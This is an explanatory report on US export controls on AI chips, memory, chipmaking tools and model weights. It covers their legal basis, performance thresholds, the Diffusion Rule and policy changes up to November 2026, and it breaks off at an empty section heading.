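# US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools: history, enforcement, credibility and effects

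## What are chip export controls, and how can US law reach a chip made in Taiwan?

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, buyers or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most capable AI chips and to the machines that make them, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It has tightened and loosened them several times, most recently on November 19, 2026. The rules count Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

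Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, and many go from there to buyers elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. Much of the law therefore concerns transactions between foreign companies.

### From design file to server

A large language model is a set of billions of stored numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and answering a question uses them in calculations. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of these multiplications can be done at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful.

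One GPU is still far from enough. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At an average of 40 percent of that peak, a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly 8,000 years on one H200 and a little over three months on 30,000. Answering one user's question takes far less work, but a popular service answers so many at once that it also needs thousands of chips. Quantity therefore matters a great deal in the policy, because a few dozen smuggled chips do little for a company that wants to train a leading model.

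Nvidia engineers in California lay out the H200 chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design file to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC relies on lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the ones that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for depositing and etching materials and for cleaning and inspecting wafers.

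The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC, or a packaging specialist such as Taiwan's ASE or America's Amkor, joins the processor and memory into one unit. A manufacturer such as Foxconn, Quanta or Supermicro then mounts the GPUs in servers, often eight to a machine, and a data center operator connects the servers.

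### The statute, the regulations and the license

Several statutes govern American exports, including weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). AI chips are dual-use, and the statute behind the chip rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the President to control exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. Under the U.S. Code, the President must control these movements "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", so the law covers a Taiwanese company shipping to Malaysia if the item itself falls under US jurisdiction.

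Congress attached a policy statement to this power, under which the government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy. The system has to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to meet new threats. Congress also stated its view that controls generally work less well when the United States alone applies them to goods widely available elsewhere.

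BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments before a rule takes effect, so a rule can bind companies on the day it appears. This gives BIS flexibility but makes its rules harder for companies to predict. BIS used the exemption in January for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and again for *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on November 16 and put into force on November 19, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The BIS press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than BIS.

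Under the EAR, an exporter first has to establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. If it is, the exporter then has to determine whether the particular shipment needs a license. An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license for a given sale, as BIS explains in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

Whether an item needs an export license often depends on the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each kind of item. Code 3A090 covers AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A 3A090 chip bound for China needs a license no matter who is buying it.

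BIS can also require a license because of who the buyer is. Its Entity List names foreign organizations involved in, or at risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to send them listed items. Because the list works by name, it can miss a business that a listed company sells. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, which Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the list, sold in November 2020. BIS never added Honor, which reportedly took some of Huawei's research teams with it and resumed dealing with American suppliers.

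Other requirements depend on how the goods will be used. An exporter who knows that a shipment will go into a Chinese supercomputer, or into a Chinese factory making advanced chips, may need a license even for items that don't otherwise require one. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. The Congressional Research Service still lists the knowledge standard as one of the limits on what companies are responsible for.

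BIS and other agencies judge each license application under a license review policy. A presumption of approval or denial means the decision will normally go that way, while case-by-case review leaves it open. The policy can matter as much as the license requirement. In January 2026 BIS kept the requirement for H200s going to China but changed the review policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review under conditions. BIS expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal. The policy can also vary with the buyer's nationality. Under eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, HBM shipped to China has a presumption of approval if it is going to, say, a South Korean company's plant, and a presumption of denial if it is going to a Chinese company's.

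BIS can require a license without publishing a rule, by notifying a company by letter that certain sales now need one. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until BIS writes to it too or publishes a general rule. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 BIS required Nvidia to seek a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits. BIS also informed the makers of EDA software that they needed licenses to sell in China.

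### A chip designed in China, made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia

A company in Shenzhen might design an AI chip above the 3A090 thresholds, order it from a foundry in Taiwan (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), and plan to sell it to a data center in Malaysia. Items in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world are subject to the EAR, but this chip falls into neither category. BIS can also claim jurisdiction based on what a product contains or how it was made.

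Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to a country under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran or North Korea. The 25 percent limit applies to both China and Malaysia. A $1,000 circuit board made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia is therefore subject to the EAR if it contains $300 of controlled American parts, but not if it contains $200. BIS has set the limit at zero for a few goods, including certain chipmaking tools that contain an American chip and are bound for China.

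None of this covers the Shenzhen company's chip, which was made using American software and machinery but contains no American parts.

The foreign direct product rule covers that contribution. BIS has written about ten versions of it, each pairing a class of products with a class of destinations, buyers or uses. The version for advanced computing applies if the chip is the "direct product" of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR. It also applies if the chip was made in a plant outside the United States and the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential American machine on the line is enough, and advanced foundries have many. The chip must also be on the control list, as this one is. The destination can be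 anywhere in the world. BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. So the chip is subject to the EAR before it leaves Taiwan.

BIS had first tried the method on one company, Huawei. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. The versions of the rule tied to the Entity List still work this way, so for certain listed companies, a foundry needs a license even for chips well below the AI thresholds.

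The foundry would also need a license to deliver the finished chips to its customer. Because the customer has its headquarters in China, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The case-by-case policy of January 2026 does not apply, since it covers only exports from the United States. The Shenzhen company might say that its chip falls below the thresholds, which a foundry cannot easily verify from a design file. BIS therefore requires foundries and packagers to treat certain advanced chips as restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise. An April rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described three ways to do so, which depend on whether BIS has approved the designer or the packager, or whether the designer meets set criteria. In November BIS narrowed the options for designers in China and in other places where these chips need a license.

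Now suppose that Nvidia designed the chip instead. BIS has jurisdiction just as before, and the license depends on who is buying in Malaysia.

| Buyer in Malaysia | Position since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | License needed, as it has been since November 2023; presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company | License needed, because BIS now lists Malaysia as a diversion risk |
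| American company's data center | No license needed on account of the destination, if the seller files reports |
| Data center giving Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power | License needed because of the use; case-by-case review |

The license requirement for subsidiaries depends on where the parent company is headquartered, regardless of the buyer's address. BIS restated this in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. The November change had a real effect for a Malaysian company because BIS had never enforced a January 2025 rule that required a license for such chips almost everywhere. "Significant" computing power means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, which takes about 760 H200s. A chip's total processing performance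 is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

Legal jurisdiction over a chip does not give American inspectors access to the Taiwanese factory that makes it. BIS's regulations commit its officials to act consistently with the host country's laws when abroad, as far as possible. A foreign foundry complies largely because it needs American tools, software and customers, and BIS can threaten its access to them. In the November rule, BIS extended the threat to governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license requirements.

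### The aims, and the reasoning from chokepoints

The government's stated reasons for the controls have shifted in emphasis. A year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it aimed to keep China from getting technologies that would modernize its military. The November 2026 rule focuses on AI models. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using large amounts of American computing power to train or run advanced AI that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Officials can also share the aim of keeping the American lead but disagree about whether to withhold chips or sell them. The Congressional Research Service describes the controls as an effort to sustain that lead and slow China's development of competing capabilities. But in January 2026, BIS cited the benefits of "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" when it made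 H200 sales to China easier to approve.

*Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer from about January 2025, describes the case for withholding AI chips from China as the chokepoint theory. Companies in the United States and a few allied or partner countries dominate the hardest steps in making these chips, and China cannot yet replace them at the same quality and scale. Because China could respond to a ban on chip sales by trying to make its own, the United States also restricts chip design (EDA) software, memory and chipmaking tools. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight control of a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The primer objects that such narrow controls leave many products just outside the restrictions, and companies on both sides have an incentive to design or buy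 those products.

A chokepoint also works only if every supplier withholds the goods. If ASML or Tokyo Electron sells a machine that Applied Materials may not, the American company loses the business and China still gets the machine. Congress had this problem in mind when it wrote about goods available elsewhere. The United States has responded partly by persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt matching controls, and partly by using the foreign direct product rule to bind their companies directly.

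Critics add that the controls push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. Defenders answer that in 2014, long before the United States restricted AI chips, Beijing set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. That doesn't fully settle the dispute, because a government can want self-sufficiency for years while its companies keep buying better foreign products until somebody stops them. China also has chokepoints in gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. In July 2025, BIS dropped its new license requirement for EDA software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing the magnets for American firms.

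## Which AI chips are restricted, and how was the limit redrawn up to January 2025?

Since 2022, BIS has used numerical thresholds to decide which AI chips are advanced enough to restrict. Nvidia has twice designed products for China that fell just below them, and after the first redesign BIS changed what it measured. By January 2025 it had also restricted the memory that AI chips need, given foundries new duties and tried to limit how many chips most countries could buy.

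### One company, then a class of chips

The earliest restrictions applied to a single buyer, so they needed no performance threshold. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei designed its own phone and AI processors, and TSMC could keep making them in Taiwan as long as their American content stayed under the de minimis limit.

BIS closed that route in May 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule could apply to TSMC because the foundry relied heavily on American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other firms, so BIS extended the rule to those too in August 2020.

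These measures cost Huawei its main chip supplier. Other Chinese companies could still order from TSMC, and most could buy Nvidia's best GPUs.

### October 2022: a fast processor with fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of a class of chips to all of China. The new code 3A090 covered chips that met two conditions. Their processing score, peak speed multiplied by bit length, had to be at least 4,800, and they had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions but excluding traffic to ordinary working memory. BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial. The same rule restricted chipmaking tools.

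BIS gave military reasons, among them nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and the speed of battlefield decisions, and added the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

The condition on links reflects how companies train large models. Thousands of GPUs each work on part of the job and must repeatedly share their results, so slow links leave them idle. The condition also kept most gaming cards outside the control, since they can compute quickly but lack fast links.

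BIS seems to have based both thresholds on Nvidia's A100, the company's main AI chip since 2020, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 scored about 15,800 and had links of 900 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 for the H800, though 400 is the more common figure, and both are well below the limit. A chip was restricted only if it met both the processing and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia did not have to reduce the processing power that the rule measured. A Chinese company could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the processing threshold.

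Slower links make extra work for engineers, who have to arrange the computation so that the chips exchange less data. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) concluded a year later that some chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside it. According to CSIS, BIS had put too much weight in 2022 on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale, and had underestimated how far a developer could get with larger numbers of weaker chips.

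### October 2023: processing power and density

BIS dropped the condition on links in October 2023. It kept the processing score, gave it the name total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more exactly, because companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. AI models consist mostly of this calculation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

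Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting a different precision. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a score of 4,992. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for tables of numbers in which half the entries are zero, but BIS leaves these out.

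The new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. This area counts every processor die in the package whose transistors rise above the silicon surface, as they do in nearly all advanced chips. It excludes dies with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon.

BIS combined the two measures in four tests, and a chip that met any one of them came under 3A090.

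| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters needed a license to sell data center chips in category 3A090.a to China, and applications faced a presumption of denial. For data center chips in 3A090.b, exporters could notify BIS 25 days ahead and ship without a license if the government did not object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and needed the same notice above it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, had a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia soon released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

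BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise match one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04, so it would fall into 3A090.a. Quarters of an A100 would escape the rule because each would have a TPP of 1,248. But the buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them.

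Nvidia's published specifications, together with the chip areas that it and industry analysts have given, produce these results:

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Over | Over |
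| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 300–400 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | Under | Under |

The limits were still based on the A100, which exceeds the TPP limit by 4 percent and the density limit of 5.92 by 2 percent. The H100's TPP and density are each more than three times the limit.

BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. Applications for most of these countries had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

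The rule was due to take effect on November 17, a month after its release, but within a week BIS told Nvidia that the new requirements applied immediately to its main data center chips. BIS was worried about delays, and had argued in the rule that a six-month wait in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking tools.

### How the H20 passed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b would have covered it. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its density also had to be under 3.2. Its density is 2.91, 9 percent below that limit.

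The H20's large die helped keep its performance density below the limit. The chip reportedly uses the same silicon as the H100 with part of the circuitry switched off. BIS counts the die's whole area, including disabled circuits, so switching some off lowers the density. If the same processing power had been on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, exporting the chip would have required notifying BIS.

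Because BIS no longer measured the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could give the H20, its replacement for the H800, the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100. The H20 had faster links than the H800 but much less processing power.

At the same time, Nvidia prepared two less powerful chips for China that came equally close to other limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

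Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, had criticized this practice at a defense forum in December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that enabled AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS did not act that quickly on the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China without a license until April 2025.

### What processing power leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but the chip may have to wait for data from its memory. CSIS compares a GPU to a very fast assembly-line worker who has to wait for materials. Engineers call the gap between processor speed and memory speed the "memory wall". Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits counted memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

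How much this matters depends on what the chip is doing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Seventy billion weights of 8 bits each take up 70 gigabytes, and if the model uses all of them for every token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes each time. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes a second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and can read 3.35 terabytes a second.

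The H20 takes about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights once, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds and can generate at most 48. The calculations for one token would take the H20 only about half a millisecond, so its processor is idle for the rest of the time. The H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100 at this task, despite having 15 percent of its TPP.

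The comparison changes when a company serves many users at once. The chip can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the number of calculations grows with each user. On these simplified figures, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44. These figures leave out the stored record of each conversation. The chip also has to read that record for every token, so long conversations help the H20.

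In training, and when a model reads a long prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once, and its calculating speed usually sets the limit. Matching one H100 at this work would take nearly seven H20s. The 2023 limits therefore weakened the chips that China could buy for training, which was BIS's stated concern, but did much less to restrict running finished models. The division between training and running models has since become less clear, because newer models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers have models generate large amounts of text during training.

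### December 2024: the memory

On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, but did not limit the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips. Until then, Chinese companies had been able to buy large amounts of HBM, which they needed for their own AI chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line. CSIS names Samsung as Huawei's main HBM supplier. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

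In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent. The two Korean companies use American chipmaking tools, so BIS could cover their HBM through the foreign direct product rule.

The measure this time was "memory bandwidth density", which is the gigabytes per second that a stack of memory can transfer, divided by its area in square millimeters. Stacks above 2 require a license. An exception allows sales to China of stacks below 3.3 under conditions that CSIS describes as strict. The seller must deliver directly to the final user, who may not put the memory into AI chips.

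A typical stack of HBM2, which dates from 2016, moves 256 gigabytes a second and covers about 92 square millimeters, for a density of 2.8. The next generation, HBM2E, moves about 460 gigabytes a second over 110 square millimeters, for a density of 4.2. The line falls between the two generations, and government officials told CSIS that they had intended this. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E at the time, while Nvidia was already using HBM3 and its successor.

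The control does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. So Samsung could not sell HBM3 stacks to Huawei, but Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies H20s, each containing 96 gigabytes of HBM3. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop China from building its own AI chips, but it meant the control did little to limit the memory bandwidth available to Chinese AI developers.

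### January 2025: what a foundry has to check

All these thresholds apply to a finished product, but a foundry may receive the design file for only one of several dies that another company will later join together. In October 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made, four years after BIS barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

BIS responded on January 16, 2025, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This rule introduced the presumption that a foundry's advanced chips are restricted data center chips, and applied it to any processor made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. ("16-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation rather than a measurement.)

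The presumption did not apply if BIS had approved the designer or if the designer met criteria for authorization, which at first depended largely on where it was headquartered. For other designers, the presumption held unless the foundry or a BIS-approved packaging company confirmed that the finished product contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. The A100 has 54 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, while a high-end phone processor of the time had about 20 billion.

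A transistor count is a weaker measure than TPP of what a chip can do, but a packager can check it without relying on the customer's claims about performance. The packager also handles the assembled product, so a designer can't keep the count under the limit by ordering several small dies separately.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Earlier rules had used TPP to decide which chips needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), released on January 13, a week before President Biden left office, also used it to count how much computing power each country could import. The rule required a license for chips in category 3A090.a worldwide, with exceptions and quotas for three groups of countries.

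Companies headquartered and located in the United States or any of 18 allies or partners could buy as many chips as they liked. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, still faced a presumption of denial.

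All other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). The rule allocated each of these countries 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS would presume approval for applications below that level and deny those above it. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States security assurances. Chips under the threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the allocation.

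A quota of 50,000 chips was enough for a large training run. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so by the earlier calculation, 30,000 of either chip can complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. But a leading AI data center could already have as many as 100,000 GPUs, according to CSIS, and companies were discussing data centers with a million.

The quota was also easier to avoid than it looks. A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these did not count toward the country's total, as the law firm Steptoe explains in Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Larger buyers could apply to become "validated end users", which meant that BIS had vetted them in advance:

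- A company based in one of the favored countries, such as Microsoft or Google, could get one authorization for data centers in most of the world. It could put no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the favored countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.
- A company based in the middle tier could get an authorization for one country at a time. Its limit there would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027, again without counting toward the national quota.

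A middle-tier company that accepted US terms could thus install more than six times its country's ordinary quota. The terms required it to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, meet US government computer security standards, and show that it could verify its chips had stayed in the country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and nearby servers. The company's government also had to reach an arrangement with the United States.

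### The control on model weights

The rule also required a license from BIS to send the weights of certain models to any country. At first, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, so a government that restricts chips for fear of what models can do has reason to worry about the weights too.

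An exception let companies from the United States and the 18 favored countries keep such weights in secure facilities almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Other companies faced a presumption of denial. BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, so that a model trained abroad on restricted American chips would come under US law.

BIS exempted published weights completely. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the control would have applied only to models ahead of anything people could download. No existing model met the threshold in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). Each stronger open model, including any from China, would have raised the threshold.

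### The arguments over the Diffusion Rule

Supporters saw the Diffusion Rule as a replacement for slow, separate negotiations. The 2023 rule had required licenses for the United Arab Emirates, and the technology company G42 got its chips only after months of talks. It had to sell its holdings in Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and partner with Microsoft. Carnegie describes the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to offer everyone similar terms through a standard procedure. Quotas would also make smuggling harder, since a middleman in a small country could no longer order unlimited chips. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule for this reason and asked the government to strengthen it. Anthropic, an American AI developer, competes with the Chinese companies that the rule was meant to hold back.

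Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against it, and Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both stood to lose sales, but they also argued that countries that could not get enough American chips would turn to Huawei, and the United States would lose the market for good.

This argument's weak point was supply. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still smuggling in foreign chips for its own use. As long as that lasted, a country that refused the American terms could not buy large quantities elsewhere. Carnegie accepts this but warns that American leverage would shrink as China learned to make advanced chips at scale. The industry's prediction was thus more plausible for 2030 than for 2025. It was not tested, because BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, as Morrison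 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

Partner countries objected to being placed in the middle tier as much as to the limits on how many chips they could buy. That tier included India and 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal. The rule also divided the European Union's single market, with ten member states in the top tier and 17 outside it. On the day the rule was released, the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argues that the design implied a two-tiered world order, but was very unlikely to work and might have the opposite of its intended effect. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, expected middle-tier countries to try first to move up to the top tier, but thought that some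 might move closer to China or form their own bloc.

The quota would have had little practical effect on most of these countries, since few planned data centers that would come anywhere near it. That makes it harder to justify placing a NATO ally like Portugal in the middle tier. The United States would have gained little security, and Portugal would still have had to ask Washington for better treatment.

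## How has US policy changed since January 2025?

President Trump took office a week after BIS released the Diffusion Rule, and his administration never enforced the rule's quotas. It restricted sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again, and later offered China the much more powerful H200. It also negotiated over some controls in trade talks with Beijing. Only half of the changes below were published as rules.

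| Date | Change | Instrument | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | License required for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | Notices to the companies | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 13, 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Announcement | Burden on companies, harm to diplomacy |
| July–August 2025 | Licenses for both chips, with 15 percent of revenue for the government | Unpublished agreement | Trade deal, keeping China on American technology |
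| September 30, 2025 | Entity List limits extended to affiliates | Interim final rule | Listed companies' use of unlisted affiliates |
| November 10, 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Final rule | None in the rule |
| December 8, 2025 | H200 sales to be allowed | Presidential announcement | Jobs, manufacturing, revenue |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Final rule, with a separate tariff | American leadership in AI |
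| May 31, 2026 | License requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad confirmed | Guidance | Exporters' questions |
| November 9, 2026 | Affiliates rule suspended to January 10, 2027 | Final rule | None in the rule |
| November 19, 2026 | New limits on remote access and on sales to several countries | Interim final rule | Chinese use of American computing power, diversion |

### The Diffusion Rule and Chinese subsidiaries

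BIS made its May 2025 announcement two days before companies had to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS adopted many of the objections industry and partner governments had raised, including the complaint about second-tier status, and promised to formally repeal and replace the rule. But the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations when BIS changed its H200 policy in January 2026, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

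Leaving the Diffusion Rule's text in place caused confusion about the November 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. That requirement was originally in the part of the EAR that deals with particular buyers and uses, but the Diffusion Rule moved the portion covering the stronger chips (category 3A090.a) into the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the subsidiary requirement still applied.

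The doubt mattered most in places like Malaysia and Singapore, where the 2023 rules did not require a license for other buyers. It did not extend to the weaker chips in 3A090.b, whose license requirement had not moved. On the most permissive reading, a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia could buy H200s without a license, while sales of some much weaker chips remained restricted. BIS probably did not intend that result, but its drafting made the reading possible.

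In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied that the license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China had ever lapsed. BIS had promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", but this requirement was older. The January 2026 rule supports this account, because in it BIS said it was maintaining a presumption of denial for those sales, which would make little sense if they needed no license.

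The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, nonetheless called the episode a loophole (FDD, 2026). It objected that companies could keep running restricted chips they had bought without a license, and that BIS had given chip producers no new duty to check for Chinese subsidiaries among their customers. The guidance does let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

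Nobody outside the companies and the government seems to know how many chips were involved. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but the region was also building many data centers for other customers. The allowance for existing operators suggests BIS thought at least some of these sales had happened.

### The H20: restricted in April, released in July

Officials told Nvidia that the H20 restriction "addresses the risk" of the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could not sell and for commitments to suppliers.

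In July 2025 Nvidia announced that US officials had assured the company they would grant licenses for the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chip in its trade deal with China over rare earth magnets. He also argued that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Neither argument concerned the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April.

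Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent.

By then Chinese officials were pressing companies to avoid the H20. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July to answer claims that the chip contained hidden ways to track or disable it, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15 percent share of that would have been $7.5 million.

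### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

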